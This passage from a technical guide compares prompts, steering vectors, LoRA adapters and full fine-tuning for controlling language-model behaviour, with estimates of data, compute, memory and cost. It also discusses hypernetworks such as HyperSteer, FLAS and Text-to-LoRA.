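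When no dataset exists for a behaviour, a model can generate the pairs from a short description. Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, made this approach popular. A strong model writes several pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, along with questions that could elicit the trait. The model to be steered answers every question under both kinds of prompt, and a judge model scores the answers. The developer discards answers that don't show the intended contrast and computes a difference of means from the rest.

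Later papers used similar numbers. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used five pairs of system prompts written by Claude Haiku 3.5 and collected 400 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. *Persona Matters* (2026) used 20 questions per trait and kept answers that scored at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied the procedure to 240 traits, with five pairs of system prompts for each. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that vectors for Llama 3 8B still performed well even when small open models wrote the contrasting prompts.

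Generated pairs are not fully independent, because many share the same system prompts. Five pairs of system prompts and 20 questions give 100 pairs of answers, but only five wordings of the trait. Suppose the wording contributes a standard deviation of 10 and everything else contributes 20. The error from wording is then 10/√5, or about 4.5, and the error from everything else is 20/√100, or 2. Adding questions reduces only the smaller error, so a developer who can add more data should first generate more system prompts.

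### The cost of 200 generated pairs

The API cost depends on how long the texts are and how many the developer has to discard. The estimate below assumes $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, but readers can substitute their chosen model's current rates. An API model rewrites an existing answer in both directions, as in Zhang and colleagues' procedure, and then judges the results. Each rewriting call includes 200 tokens of instructions, each judging call includes a 500-token rubric, and each verdict takes 10 tokens.

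| Cost of 200 pairs (400 texts) | Answers of 300 tokens | Reasoning of 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | $2.40 | $14.64 |
| Judging | $1.02 | $3.06 |
| Total if every text passes | $3.42 | $17.70 |
| Total if every text takes five attempts | $17.10 | $88.50 |

Zhang and colleagues allow at most five attempts per rewrite, so the last row is a pessimistic case. A model would cost more if its provider charged for hidden reasoning. In the persona vectors procedure, the steered model writes the answers on the developer's own GPU. The developer pays for API calls only to generate the system prompts and questions, for a few cents, and to judge the answers, for about a dollar.

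Checking the pairs by hand takes longer than generating them. Four hundred answers of 300 tokens come to about 90,000 words, or six hours of reading at 250 words per minute. Reading a random sample of 40 pairs takes a little over an hour and is often enough to reveal a consistent difference in length, tone or format.

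## How many examples prompts and fine-tuned adapters need

An instruction needs no examples, and a few-shot prompt often has fewer than ten. A LoRA adapter can learn a simple behaviour from about ten to a hundred written answers if the model can already do it. For specialized writing, developers may train on thousands of examples. Steering does not consistently need less data than LoRA, and the studies that compare them on small datasets all put the adapter at some disadvantage.

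### Instructions

A developer who can describe a behaviour can write a prompt for it without collecting examples. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two such prompts on Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. The model had to answer ordinary requests while bringing in a given concept. One prompt was a fixed sentence that named the concept and told the model to include related content. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the other prompt, tailoring it to the concept's description.

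A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the fixed sentence raised the overall score by 0.98 and the tailored prompt by 1.03. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.60 and 0.84, so tailoring the prompt made more difference on the smaller model.

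The developer still needs test cases to find out whether an instruction works. If it succeeds on 80% of 50 test requests, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Testing 200 requests would halve the standard error. Steered and fine-tuned models need the same tests, so testing doesn't put prompting at a disadvantage.

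### Few-shot and many-shot prompts

Some behaviours, such as the way a company closes its support emails, are easier to show than to describe. A few-shot prompt can show them with a handful of examples. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), for instance, used a prompt with six examples in a multiple-choice test of truthfulness.

The first few examples usually help most, because they establish the format, length and tone that the answers share. Later ones mostly add rarer cases. Models with long contexts can take many-shot prompts, which contain hundreds of examples, but the returns diminish. If each doubling of the number of examples removed a fifth of the remaining failures, going from 4 to 64 examples would leave 41% of the failures seen with 4. Reducing failures by the same proportion again would take 1,024 examples. Performance on real tasks may level off sooner,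 so it makes sense to try 0, 4, 16 and 64 examples on the same test cases before writing more.

The model has to process these examples again with every request. An example as long as the reference question and answer takes up 600 tokens, so a 1,000-token system prompt has room for only one alongside its instructions. A hundred such examples take up 60,000 tokens and 7.9 GB of KV cache. The reference model's 128,000-token context could hold at most 212 plus the request.

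Training, by contrast, processes the examples a fixed number of times. Each pass takes about three times the arithmetic of prefill, so three training passes over a hundred examples take about as much compute as prefilling them for nine requests. Prompt caching reduces the repeated prefill, but the examples still occupy memory and each generated token still attends to them. A few-shot prompt makes the most sense when traffic is low or the examples change often. It also takes little compute to test whether a set of examples produces the right behaviour in a prompt before training on it.

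### When an adapter runs out of capacity

An adapter's rank limits how much it can learn. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* measured this limit by training Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two large datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. It compared ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning and tuned the learning rate for each.

Each run went through the data once, so the number of training steps also indicates how many examples the model had seen. For high-rank adapters, the loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the training answers, fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples therefore reduces the loss as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. Full fine-tuning followed nearly the same line. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the earlier this happened. They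 kept learning after that, but less efficiently.

Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, looked for the same limit while training Qwen3 4B as a clinical scribe. With 1,000 examples, it found that every rank from 1 to 64 had enough capacity. Only full fine-tuning reached a lower training loss than rank 1. With 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 started to fall behind full fine-tuning, while rank 8 and above still matched it. Each example had about 1,000 output tokens, so the 30,000 examples contained about 30 million tokens of answers.

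Three hundred answers of the reference length contain 90,000 tokens, while a rank-1 adapter on all the reference model's linear layers has 2.6 million trained numbers. A developer teaching a tone or a refusal policy from a few hundred examples is therefore unlikely to run out of capacity at any rank. Overfitting is a more realistic risk, and a small adapter may help reduce it. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) note in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* that LoRA can outperform full fine-tuning when full fine-tuning overfits the dataset.

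One result seems to contradict this. *Steer2Edit* (2026) fine-tuned models on the small example sets it used for steering, and rank-1 LoRA had weak effects in all three settings. In the setting that aimed to shorten the model's reasoning, full fine-tuning worked, with about the same trade-off between length and accuracy as steering. *Steer2Edit* attributes LoRA's weak effect there to limited capacity, but undertraining seems more likely given Baseten's results at 1,000 examples. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so an adapter trained at the lower rate may barely change.

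An adapter's performance also depends on which matrices it modifies. On Llama 3.1 8B, Thinking Machines found that a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices, although both had about 0.25 billion parameters. Adapting the attention matrices as well as the feed-forward ones brought no further benefit. The pattern also held on a small subset of the reasoning data, so someone with few examples shouldn't restrict the adapter to attention.

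Reinforcement learning requires even less capacity, because a right-or-wrong score provides only about one bit of information per answer. Thinking Machines trained on roughly 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits, and rank-1 adapters performed as well as full fine-tuning. The developer doesn't need example answers, but does need many problems and a reliable way to score the attempts.

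### What determines the number of examples

How many examples are needed depends mostly on whether the model can already do what they show. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on only ten answers per task in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*. In one task, the model had to solve programming problems in C++ when the request didn't specify a language. The models already knew some C++, so the ten solutions, which could not have taught the language from scratch, mainly had to teach them to choose it.

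Prompting is a quick way to estimate how much data fine-tuning will need. If a clear instruction or a few examples produce the behaviour, fine-tuning only has to make it the default, and tens or hundreds of example answers may be enough. If every prompt fails, the model probably lacks some knowledge or skill, and the developer should plan for a much larger dataset or a stronger model.

More behaviours also require more examples, because each one needs examples from the range of situations where it should appear. Five unrelated behaviours with 70 answers each make a set of 350. A conditional behaviour also needs examples of situations where it should not appear. If an adapter has to refuse questions about drug doses but answer other health questions, training on refusals alone may teach it to refuse both.

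Fine-tuned models also copy other features that their training answers share. Yang and colleagues told DeepSeek to write training answers related to the concept, even if they were not fully coherent. On Gemma 2 2B, relevance to the request then fell by 0.30 points out of 2 with LoRA and 0.68 with full fine-tuning, compared with 0.11 with the tailored prompt. Some of the loss probably comes from the training answers, so fixing or removing poor ones may help more than adding new ones.

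### Twenty-three methods on the same examples

Yang and colleagues also compared how well 23 methods work with less data. For each concept, DeepSeek answered 72 requests twice, once with the concept and once without, which gave 144 labelled rows of one answer each. They built every control from 6, 12, 36, 72 and 144 rows, and calculated what share of the full-data gain each smaller set recovered. They used 50 concepts for most methods and 20 for full fine-tuning, which takes more compute.

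These shares appear only in a plot, without exact values. On Gemma 2 9B, difference of means and HyperSteer, which uses a separate network to generate steering vectors, recovered a relatively large share of their full effect from a few rows of data. LoRA and three trained steering methods, ReFT-r1, A-PSR and FLAS, needed more data to approach theirs.

The 24-row gains come from a separate test of how much the choice of rows matters, and are averaged over five random subsets. The table compares them with the gains from all 144 rows on the study's English test prompts. Each percentage is the 24-row gain divided by the 144-row gain.

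| Method | What it builds from the rows | Gemma 2 2B: gain at 24 and 144 rows | Gemma 2 9B: gain at 24 and 144 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | Nothing | 0.79, 0.84 (93%) | 1.06, 1.03 (103%) |
| Difference of means | One vector, by subtraction | 0.03, 0.22 (12%) | 0.21, 0.35 (60%) |
| ReFT-r1 | One vector, by training | 0.10, 0.45 (23%) | 0.23, 0.58 (40%) |
| LoReFT | Rank-4 edits to activations at four layers | 0.53, 0.88 (61%) | 0.59, 0.92 (64%) |
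| A-PSR | Vectors at every layer, with variable strength | 0.63, 0.95 (66%) | 0.91, 1.18 (78%) |
| HyperSteer | A network that generates vectors | 0.25, 0.58 (43%) | 0.71, 0.91 (78%) |
| FLAS | A network that shifts activations in several steps | 0.05, 0.62 (9%) | 0.17, 0.85 (20%) |
| LoRA | A rank-4 adapter at four layers | 0.39, 0.80 (49%) | 0.09, 0.69 (14%) |
| Full fine-tuning | New values for all weights | 0.37, 0.73 (52%) | 0.32, 0.59 (54%) |

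These percentages are rough because the two tests used different prompts and different ways of picking tokens. The tailored prompt uses no rows, so its share should be 100% on both models. It came out at 93% and 103%, so the mismatch alone probably causes an error of several points, and the error could be larger for other methods. The estimates mostly agree with the published description for the 9B model, except for A-PSR, possibly because its performance drops sharply below 24 rows.

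A method's family is a poor predictor of how much data it needs. Among the trained steering methods in the table, the share on the 2B model ranges from 9% for FLAS to 66% for A-PSR. A method with a high share can still have a small effect. On the 2B model, LoRA gained more from 24 rows than difference of means did from all 144. On the 9B model, difference of means gained more from 24 rows, but LoRA gained twice as much from the full set.

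With so few rows, the gain also depends on which ones the developer has. On the 2B model, the gain for a typical concept varied between subsets with a standard deviation of 0.10 for LoRA and 0.16 for full fine-tuning, about a quarter and two-fifths of their average gains, respectively.

#### How fair the comparison is

Yang and colleagues list one LoRA configuration for each model, with no separate settings for small datasets. The adapter trained only on answers that contained the concept, in batches of 36 on a single GPU, for 24 passes. The full set has 72 such answers, or two batches per pass, which gives 48 updates. Twenty-four rows contain only about 12 such answers, less than one batch, so the adapter gets about 24 updates. A developer with 12 answers could use smaller batches and choose the number of passes by testing on held-out requests.

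The adapter also modified only the attention output matrix, at four layers, and Thinking Machines found that attention-only adapters underperform. The learning rate for the 9B model was more than five times that for the 2B model, and 125 times the rate for full fine-tuning. This may help explain why LoRA did so much worse on the larger model at 24 rows, but Yang and colleagues did not test it separately.

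The steering methods were not tuned for small sets either. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using the full data and kept it fixed, but Bas and Novak found that vectors from small sets work best at low strengths. Two of the best performers at 24 rows also used information beyond those rows. HyperSteer started from a pretrained network that learns across many concepts, and A-PSR used the tailored prompts to learn its intervention.

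The tasks should suit steering because the concepts come from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for Gemma 2, in which each feature has its own direction in the activations. A conditional policy, such as the one on drug doses, may be much harder to express with a single vector.

The tailored prompt outperformed every method trained on 24 rows, on both models. DeepSeek wrote it from a description of the concept and could add its own examples, but did not receive the rows. This is a fair test when the developer can describe the behaviour, since DeepSeek also needed the description to generate the training data. It is much weaker evidence about a house style that exists only as a collection of past emails. The most useful comparison for that case would be a few-shot prompt containing the same dozen answers, but none of the 23 methods uses one.

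### Steering and LoRA on TruthfulQA

Luo and colleagues made a narrower comparison, using the instruction-tuned version of the reference model and TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Their method, SKOP, adds difference-of-means vectors to the queries in every attention head. In the 20% of heads where adding the vector is most likely to do damage, SKOP first removes the parts of it that would draw attention away from important tokens.

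They gave SKOP and a rank-16 adapter the same number of training examples and varied that number. SKOP was substantially more truthful at every size. As the dataset grew, the adapter steadily lost accuracy on four tests of other abilities, while SKOP's accuracy stayed stable. Luo and colleagues plot the results by size. Their main experiment gives these scores:

| Control on Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA score | Average accuracy on other tests |
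|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| Rank-16 LoRA | 55.4 | 34.2 |
| Query steering without SKOP's correction | 66.1 | 26.6 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 55.5 |

To work out which parts of the vector to remove, SKOP used another 4,000 examples of ordinary tasks, including arithmetic problems from one of the datasets used for testing. As few as 250 such examples helped. LoRA received none, although mixing ordinary tasks into the training data is a common way to preserve a model's other abilities. When no parts of the vector were removed, query steering damaged those abilities more than LoRA did.

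The adapter's configuration was also unfavourable. Luo and colleagues placed it only on the query and key matrices, which matches the part of the model that SKOP edits but leaves out the feed-forward matrices. They describe the adapter's settings as standard, but they searched for the best-scoring steering strength. With LoRA, accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 75.2% to 29.0%, which suggests that the adapter was overtrained. A lower learning rate or fewer passes over the training data might have preserved more of that accuracy.

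Truthfulness suits steering to some extent, because the model can often already produce the correct answer, and steering only has to make it more likely than the popular one. The gap between the methods was smaller on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, where the truthfulness score rose from 67.5 to 70.8 with LoRA and to 74.8 with SKOP. Luo and colleagues didn't test a prompt that asks for truthful answers. In their multiple-choice version, every method started from the same six-example prompt. The unmodified Llama model answered 72.0% of questions correctly with that prompt, compared with 75.0% with LoRA and 84.2% with SKOP, so steering can add to what a few-shot prompt achieves. Luo and colleagues describe the comparison as a reference point that doesn't cover fine-tuning methods exhaustively.

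### Ten answers with and without labelled prompts

Hsu and colleagues tested even smaller training sets on 11 tasks and four models. Their method, CLAS, adjusts the steering strength for each token:

*h*′ = *h* + (*c* · [*h*, 1]) *d*

Here *d* is a fixed steering vector and [*h*, 1] is the activation with a 1 added at the end. The product of [*h*, 1] and the trained vector *c* determines how much of *d* to add. CLAS learned *c* from ten requests with model answers, and a rank-1 LoRA adapter learned from the same ten. Hsu and colleagues report that CLAS matched or outperformed LoRA when labelled data was limited. Each test used 50 requests per task.

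For CLAS, Hsu and colleagues also used 50 to 200 labelled prompts per task to compute the direction *d*. CLAS therefore only had to learn when to steer and how strongly from the ten answers, while the adapter had to learn the direction as well. On the reference model, CLAS has 4,097 trained numbers per layer and the adapter has 18,432.

Labelling a prompt takes less time than writing an answer, since someone only has to mark whether the prompt contains the concept. At ten seconds per label and three minutes per answer, 200 labels take about half an hour, and so do ten answers. In that combined time, someone could have written about 20 answers for the adapter, which might have narrowed the gap.

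### Example counts by method

The counts below are what researchers used or found sufficient, and smaller sets might also have worked. The units also differ, since each pair contains two texts and each fine-tuning answer has to be good enough for the model to copy.

| Method | Examples | Task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0 | Bringing a concept into answers | Yang and colleagues |
| Few-shot prompt | 6 worked examples | Multiple-choice truthfulness | Luo and colleagues |
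| Difference of means | 100 to 150 pairs for a stable vector | Most of 36 behaviours, tested with two answer options | Braun |
| Difference of means | 100 positive and 100 negative texts | Each of 50 behaviours, including personality traits | Bas and Novak |
| CLAS | 50 to 200 labelled prompts and 10 answers | Each of 11 tasks, including C++ solutions | Hsu and colleagues |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10 answers | The same 11 tasks | Hsu and colleagues |
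| LoRA, rank 4 | 72 answers | One concept per adapter | Yang and colleagues |
| Full fine-tuning | 72 answers | One concept per model | Yang and colleagues |
| LoRA, ranks 1 to 64 | 1,000 to 30,000 answers | Clinical scribe | Baseten |
| LoRA with reinforcement learning | About 10,000 problems, 32 attempts each | Mathematics | Thinking Machines |

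## Compute to build a control from activations or by gradient training

Building a steering vector or a LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model takes seconds or minutes on one GPU and costs a few dollars at most. The compute needed to build a control is therefore rarely a reason to choose one method over another for a small model. It matters more for very large models, long training runs and methods that first require training another large network, such as a sparse autoencoder.

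### Difference of means

Computing a difference of means takes only forward passes. Two hundred pairs of 300-token texts contain 120,000 tokens, so the reference model needs:

2 × 8 billion × 120,000 = 1.9 × 10¹⁵ operations

That is 1.9 quadrillion. The software can also stop each run at the chosen layer, because the layers above it don't affect the activation. For a vector at layer 15 of 32, this saves more than half the computation. If the model has to write the texts first, as in the persona vectors procedure, writing them takes longer than extracting the activations, because the model generates them one token at a time.

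### Vectors trained by gradient descent

A developer can also train a steering vector on example answers. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for bringing concepts into a model's answers, describe two ways to do this. The simpler one optimizes a vector *w*, as Dunefsky and Cohan did with a single example, and adds it to every token's activation. The other, ReFT-r1, also learns how hard to push. It first scores each token's activation *h*ᵢ by how far it already points along *w*:

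*a*ᵢ = max(0, *h*ᵢ · *w*)

ReFT-r1 then averages the highest scores in the text, multiplies *w* by that average, and adds the result to every activation. The same vector can therefore detect a concept and steer towards it. LoReFT, a related method, trains low-rank matrices instead of a single vector, so it can edit several directions at once.

These methods leave the model's weights frozen, but they still need a backward pass. The vector affects the answer only through the layers above it, so the software has to trace the error back through those layers to find out how to change the vector. Because the matrices in those layers are frozen, this takes 2 operations per parameter per token instead of the 4 in full training. The layers below the vector need no backward pass. A vector at layer 15 has 17 layers above it, so the total is:

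2 + 2 × 17/32 = 3.1 operations per parameter per token

Training a LoRA adapter on every layer requires backpropagating through the whole model, which brings the total to 4. The adapter's matrices are so small that they add less than 1%.

Preference training uses two answers to each request and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. This roughly doubles the number of answer tokens to process. Some versions also compare the result with the unsteered model, which adds a forward pass for each answer. The extra compute may be worthwhile. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng et al., 2026) lists AxBench scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, of 0.606 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.892 on the 9B model for RePS, a preference-trained method. ReFT-r1 scored 0.509 and 0.630.

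### What has to fit in GPU memory

All these methods must hold the model's weights in memory, which takes 16.1 GB for the reference model. Computing a difference of means takes little more memory, because the software can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them.

Full fine-tuning needs far more memory. Li and colleagues give a rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion parameters, or 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. A common setup uses 2 bytes per parameter for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimizer, the part of the training software that computes each update. LoRA needs gradients and optimizer data only for the adapter. A rank-16 adapter has 42 million parameters, so at 16 bytes each it takes 0.7 GB during training. A single vector takes 66 KB by the same calculation.

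Li and colleagues also report that LoRA cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, the size of the model's weights alone. Their rule of thumb predicts 2.8 TB for full fine-tuning, so it can overestimate memory use by more than a factor of two.

The backward pass also needs activations from the forward pass. In the reference model, these take roughly 5 MB per token if the software keeps all of them, or 2.6 GB for a 500-token example. With gradient checkpointing, the software keeps only each layer's input and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches that layer. This reduces the memory for the same example to 131 MB. Recomputing takes about as much arithmetic as another forward pass, so LoRA's 4 operations become about 6. With the memory saved, the reference model and its adapter can fit on a 24 GB consumer GPU with small batches.

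Compressing the frozen weights saves more memory. Li and colleagues cite a 65-billion-parameter model that researchers fine-tuned on a single 48 GB GPU. Its weights would take 130 GB at 16 bits each, but they take about 33 GB at 4 bits.

### The reference case in minutes and dollars

The reference LoRA run makes three passes over 1,000 examples of 500 tokens, or 1.5 million tokens in total. At 4 operations per parameter per token, it takes 48 quadrillion operations, 25 times as many as extracting the activations from 200 pairs. An H100 peaks at about one quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. For the table, we assume an H100 reaches 40% of that speed and rents for $3 an hour.

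| Control on the reference model | Tokens processed | Operations per parameter per token | Total, in quadrillions | H100 time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, 200 pairs | 120,000 | 2 | 1.9 | 5 seconds | $0.004 |
| Trained vector at layer 15 | 1.5 million | 3.1 | 37 | 1.5 minutes | $0.08 |
| LoRA on all layers | 1.5 million | 4 | 48 | 2 minutes | $0.10 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.5 million | 6 | 72 | 3 minutes | $0.15 |

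These times exclude loading the model, which can take longer than the extraction. Small batches also use the GPU less efficiently, so a real training run could easily take several times as long. Full fine-tuning needs two 80 GB GPUs under the 16 GB rule. The second GPU halves the elapsed time at best, but total GPU time stays about the same.

A hosted service costs more but saves the setup work. In November 2026, Thinking Machines charged $0.44 per million training tokens for Qwen3-8B on Tinker, which covers the forward and backward passes. The reference run would cost $0.66 at that price, or $2.19 on the newer Qwen3.5-9B at $1.463 per million tokens. Tinker doesn't return activations, but the extraction's 120,000 tokens would cost about 5 cents at Qwen3-8B's training price.

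With both methods, computing the control therefore costs less than preparing the examples. Generating and judging 200 pairs through an API costs at least $3.42 by the earlier estimate, and writing 1,000 training answers by hand would take 50 hours at three minutes each. Even a search over twenty layers or learning rates would cost only a few dollars of GPU time.

### Measured costs

AUSteer, the method Feng and colleagues use to steer at most 100 numbers in the activations, chooses those numbers using only forward passes. On an H100 with Gemma 2 9B, this took 14 minutes and 41 seconds and used 18 GB of memory, the same as running the model normally. ITI, an older method that trains small classifiers on the activations in addition to running forward passes, took four minutes longer.

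AUSteer's time covers all seven tasks, which had 6,700 pairs in total. At the same rate, 200 pairs would take about 26 seconds. Feng and colleagues processed one text at a time, averaging 66 milliseconds each. Jin and colleagues, in a separate test with the same model on an A100, an older GPU, measured 57 milliseconds to process one prompt. Most of this time is probably the fixed overhead of each pass rather than arithmetic, so processing the texts in batches should be much faster.

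Feng and colleagues also prepared AUSteer for a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B. Preparation with 1,000 pairs took about 15 minutes and 40 GB of memory. At that rate, 200 pairs would take about three minutes. Steering slowed the test runs by about 3% on both models, from 53:12 to 54:41 minutes on Gemma and from 3:46 to 3:54 on Llama.

For ReFT-r1, Jin and colleagues cite about 666 "TFLOPs" of training compute per concept. The figure comes from *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025), which reports 666.27 ± 20.74 trillion operations per vector. "TFLOPs" here means total operations, although people also use the abbreviation for operations per second.

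The measurement appears to be for Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2.6 billion parameters. At 4 operations per parameter per token, 666 trillion operations would process about 64,000 tokens, or three passes over 72 answers of 300 tokens. An H100 would need less than two seconds. The same training on a model of the reference size would take about 2 quadrillion operations, almost the same as computing a difference of means from 200 pairs. Training a vector can therefore take as little compute as a difference of means if it uses fewer tokens.

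### Models with several hundred billion parameters

The reference LoRA run remains affordable on much larger models. At Thinking Machines' prices for 1.5 million training tokens, it costs:

| Model on Tinker | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Price per million training tokens | Reference LoRA run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | $0.44 | $0.66 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | $6.60 | $9.90 |
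| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | $14.58 | $21.87 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 | $48.00 |

The last three are mixture-of-experts models, so their operation counts depend on the parameters they use for each token. GLM-5.3 needs five times as many operations as Qwen3-8B but costs 33 times as much, partly because Thinking Machines charges more for training with long contexts and offers GLM-5.3 only with a 256,000-token context.

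A model that uses all its parameters for every token needs more arithmetic. If such a model had 400 billion parameters, the LoRA run would take 2,400 quadrillion operations, or 100 minutes of H100 time. That would cost about $5, although it would take ten GPUs just to hold the weights.

For steering, the main expense is renting enough GPUs to hold the model. GLM-5.3 needs at least 19, which usually means three servers with eight each. An hour on all 24 costs $72 at $3 per GPU, more than three times as much as training the adapter on Tinker. Extracting the activations from 200 pairs takes about 10 quadrillion operations, which 24 GPUs could do in about a second, so most of the rental pays for loading and setup. A developer who plans to serve the steered model needs these GPUs anyway, so building the vector adds almost no cost.

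By the rule of 16 GB per billion parameters, full fine-tuning of GLM-5.3 would need 12 TB of memory, or 151 GPUs with 80 GB each. This memory requirement is a strong reason to choose LoRA or steering for a very large model.

Training also becomes expensive when the dataset is large. The reinforcement learning experiment described earlier used 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. At 1,000 tokens per attempt, that is 320 million tokens to generate and then train on. At Tinker's prices, both steps together would cost about $330 on Qwen3-8B and $8,600 on GLM-5.3.

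### Networks that generate controls from a description

A hypernetwork is a network that produces the parameters for another network. A developer can train one on many behaviours so that it turns a written description of a new behaviour into a steering vector or an adapter. Training the hypernetwork takes a lot of compute, but each new behaviour then needs no examples or training of its own.

#### HyperSteer

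HyperSteer takes the user's request and a description, such as "legal terminology", and outputs a steering vector. Sun and colleagues built it by copying the steered model, removing some of the last layers and adding attention modules that read the steered model's activations. For Gemma 2 2B, HyperSteer has almost as many parameters as the model, so it roughly doubles the memory needed for weights.

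Sun and colleagues trained it on sets of 10 to 16,000 behaviours and measured how much computation it needed to match ReFT-r1's loss on ten of them. They fitted a curve for the cost per behaviour, in trillions of operations, with *c* behaviours in the training set:

cost per behaviour = 87.7 + 1,521 × e^(−0.0034*c*)

With 10 behaviours, HyperSteer needs about 1,560 trillion operations per behaviour, more than twice as many as ReFT-r1. The two methods need the same number at about 284 behaviours. With thousands of behaviours, HyperSteer's number falls to about 88 trillion operations per behaviour.

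This break-even point matters little in practice, because training 284 separate ReFT-r1 vectors would take only about eight minutes on an H100 and cost 40 cents. The break-even point also assumes that training stops as soon as HyperSteer matches ReFT-r1. The final version of HyperSteer made three passes over all 16,000 behaviours, with 72 examples for each. At 300 tokens per example, that takes on the order of 10,000 quadrillion operations, or about seven hours on an H100. Training 16,000 separate vectors would take about as much compute.

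The full training run enables HyperSteer to handle new behaviours. On Gemma 2 2B, it scored 0.608 on behaviours absent from its training data, compared with 0.509 for ReFT-r1 vectors trained on each behaviour. The 1.15 million training examples would cost under $70 at Wu and colleagues' rate of less than $0.00006 per example.

#### FLAS

FLAS, the method in *Beyond Steering Vector*, moves each activation in several small steps instead of adding one fixed vector. A small network computes each step from the description and the current activation. Jin and colleagues use three steps. The trained part is a single transformer layer, far smaller than HyperSteer, with 97.6 million parameters for Gemma 2 2B and 255 million for the 9B model.

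Jin and colleagues set a limit of 80,000 training updates for the 2B model, each with 32 examples of at most 256 tokens. Reaching this limit would take up to 8,000 quadrillion operations, or between five and six hours on an H100. That is about as much compute as building 12,000 ReFT-r1 vectors. The actual compute was lower because they stopped training early and gradients only had to pass through the upper layers.

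The number of training behaviours matters more than this compute. FLAS needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training behaviours to outperform prompting on unseen behaviours with the 2B model. Each FLAS network also works with only one base model. A developer with a dozen behaviours would do better to build separate controls, unless someone has already trained a FLAS network for their model. A tailored prompt is even simpler, since setting it up takes one call to a stronger model.

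#### Delay from HyperSteer and FLAS

HyperSteer runs once per request, before the answer starts, while FLAS also runs for every token of the answer. Jin and colleagues measured both on an A100, with one request at a time:

| Control | 2B: prefill | 2B: each answer token | 9B: prefill | 9B: each answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 ms | 34.1 ms | 57.0 ms | 57.2 ms |
| Difference of means | 35.9 ms | 34.5 ms | 59.8 ms | 57.0 ms |
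| HyperSteer | 124.1 ms | 34.8 ms | 182.3 ms | 57.9 ms |
| FLAS | 55.1 ms | 51.8 ms | 93.6 ms | 79.5 ms |

On the 9B model, HyperSteer delays the first token by about an eighth of a second. FLAS delays it less, but loses this advantage after about five tokens. Over a 300-token answer, FLAS adds 6.7 seconds to the unsteered model's 17 seconds.

A faster implementation could reduce this delay. Even without steering, processing a whole prompt took about as long as generating one token, which suggests that fixed software overhead accounts for most of the measured time. By parameter count, the three steps of FLAS add about 8% to the arithmetic for each token on the 9B model, but the measured slowdown was 39%. Jin and colleagues expect an optimized version to add 18 to 22%.

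A simpler version of HyperSteer reads only the description, so the developer can compute its vector once and reuse it for every request. This removes the delay, but the score on unseen behaviours falls from 0.934 to 0.633 on the 9B model.

#### Text-to-LoRA

*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that generates a LoRA adapter from a description of a task. A text encoder turns the description into a vector. For each matrix to adapt, the network combines this vector with learned codes for the layer and the type of matrix, then outputs the adapter's matrices *A* and *B*. The largest version has 55 million trained parameters and produces rank-8 adapters for the query and value matrices of Mistral 7B.

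Generating an adapter takes very little computation. With 32 layers and two matrices in each, the network produces 64 pairs of *A* and *B*, which takes about 7 billion operations. That is less than half of what the reference model uses for a single token, though the text encoder adds more. The developer generates the adapter once per task, so later requests have no delay beyond that of an ordinary LoRA adapter.

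Training the network that generates adapters takes far more compute, because every example has to pass forwards and backwards through the frozen language model. Charakorn and colleagues trained theirs on 479 tasks. If the network makes as many passes over the data as separate adapters would, training it takes about as much compute as training 479 adapters. The compute saved would match that amount only after the network had generated adapters for about 479 more tasks that would otherwise have needed training.

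The generated adapters are also somewhat worse than trained ones. On eight benchmarks that the hypernetwork had not trained on, they averaged 73.9%, compared with 75.8% for adapters trained on each benchmark. A single adapter trained on all 479 tasks scored 71.9%. A developer whose tasks resemble one another could use that shared adapter, which scores only two points below the generated ones and needs no hypernetwork.

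Later work applies the same idea to other kinds of text. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* describes a method that turns new information into an adapter, so the model can use that information without further fine-tuning. In *vSFT* (2026), a hypernetwork updates an agent's weights in response to a supervisor's written feedback. These methods let a developer store and edit a control as text and generate the adapter only when needed.

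## Compute to build a control from a sparse dictionary

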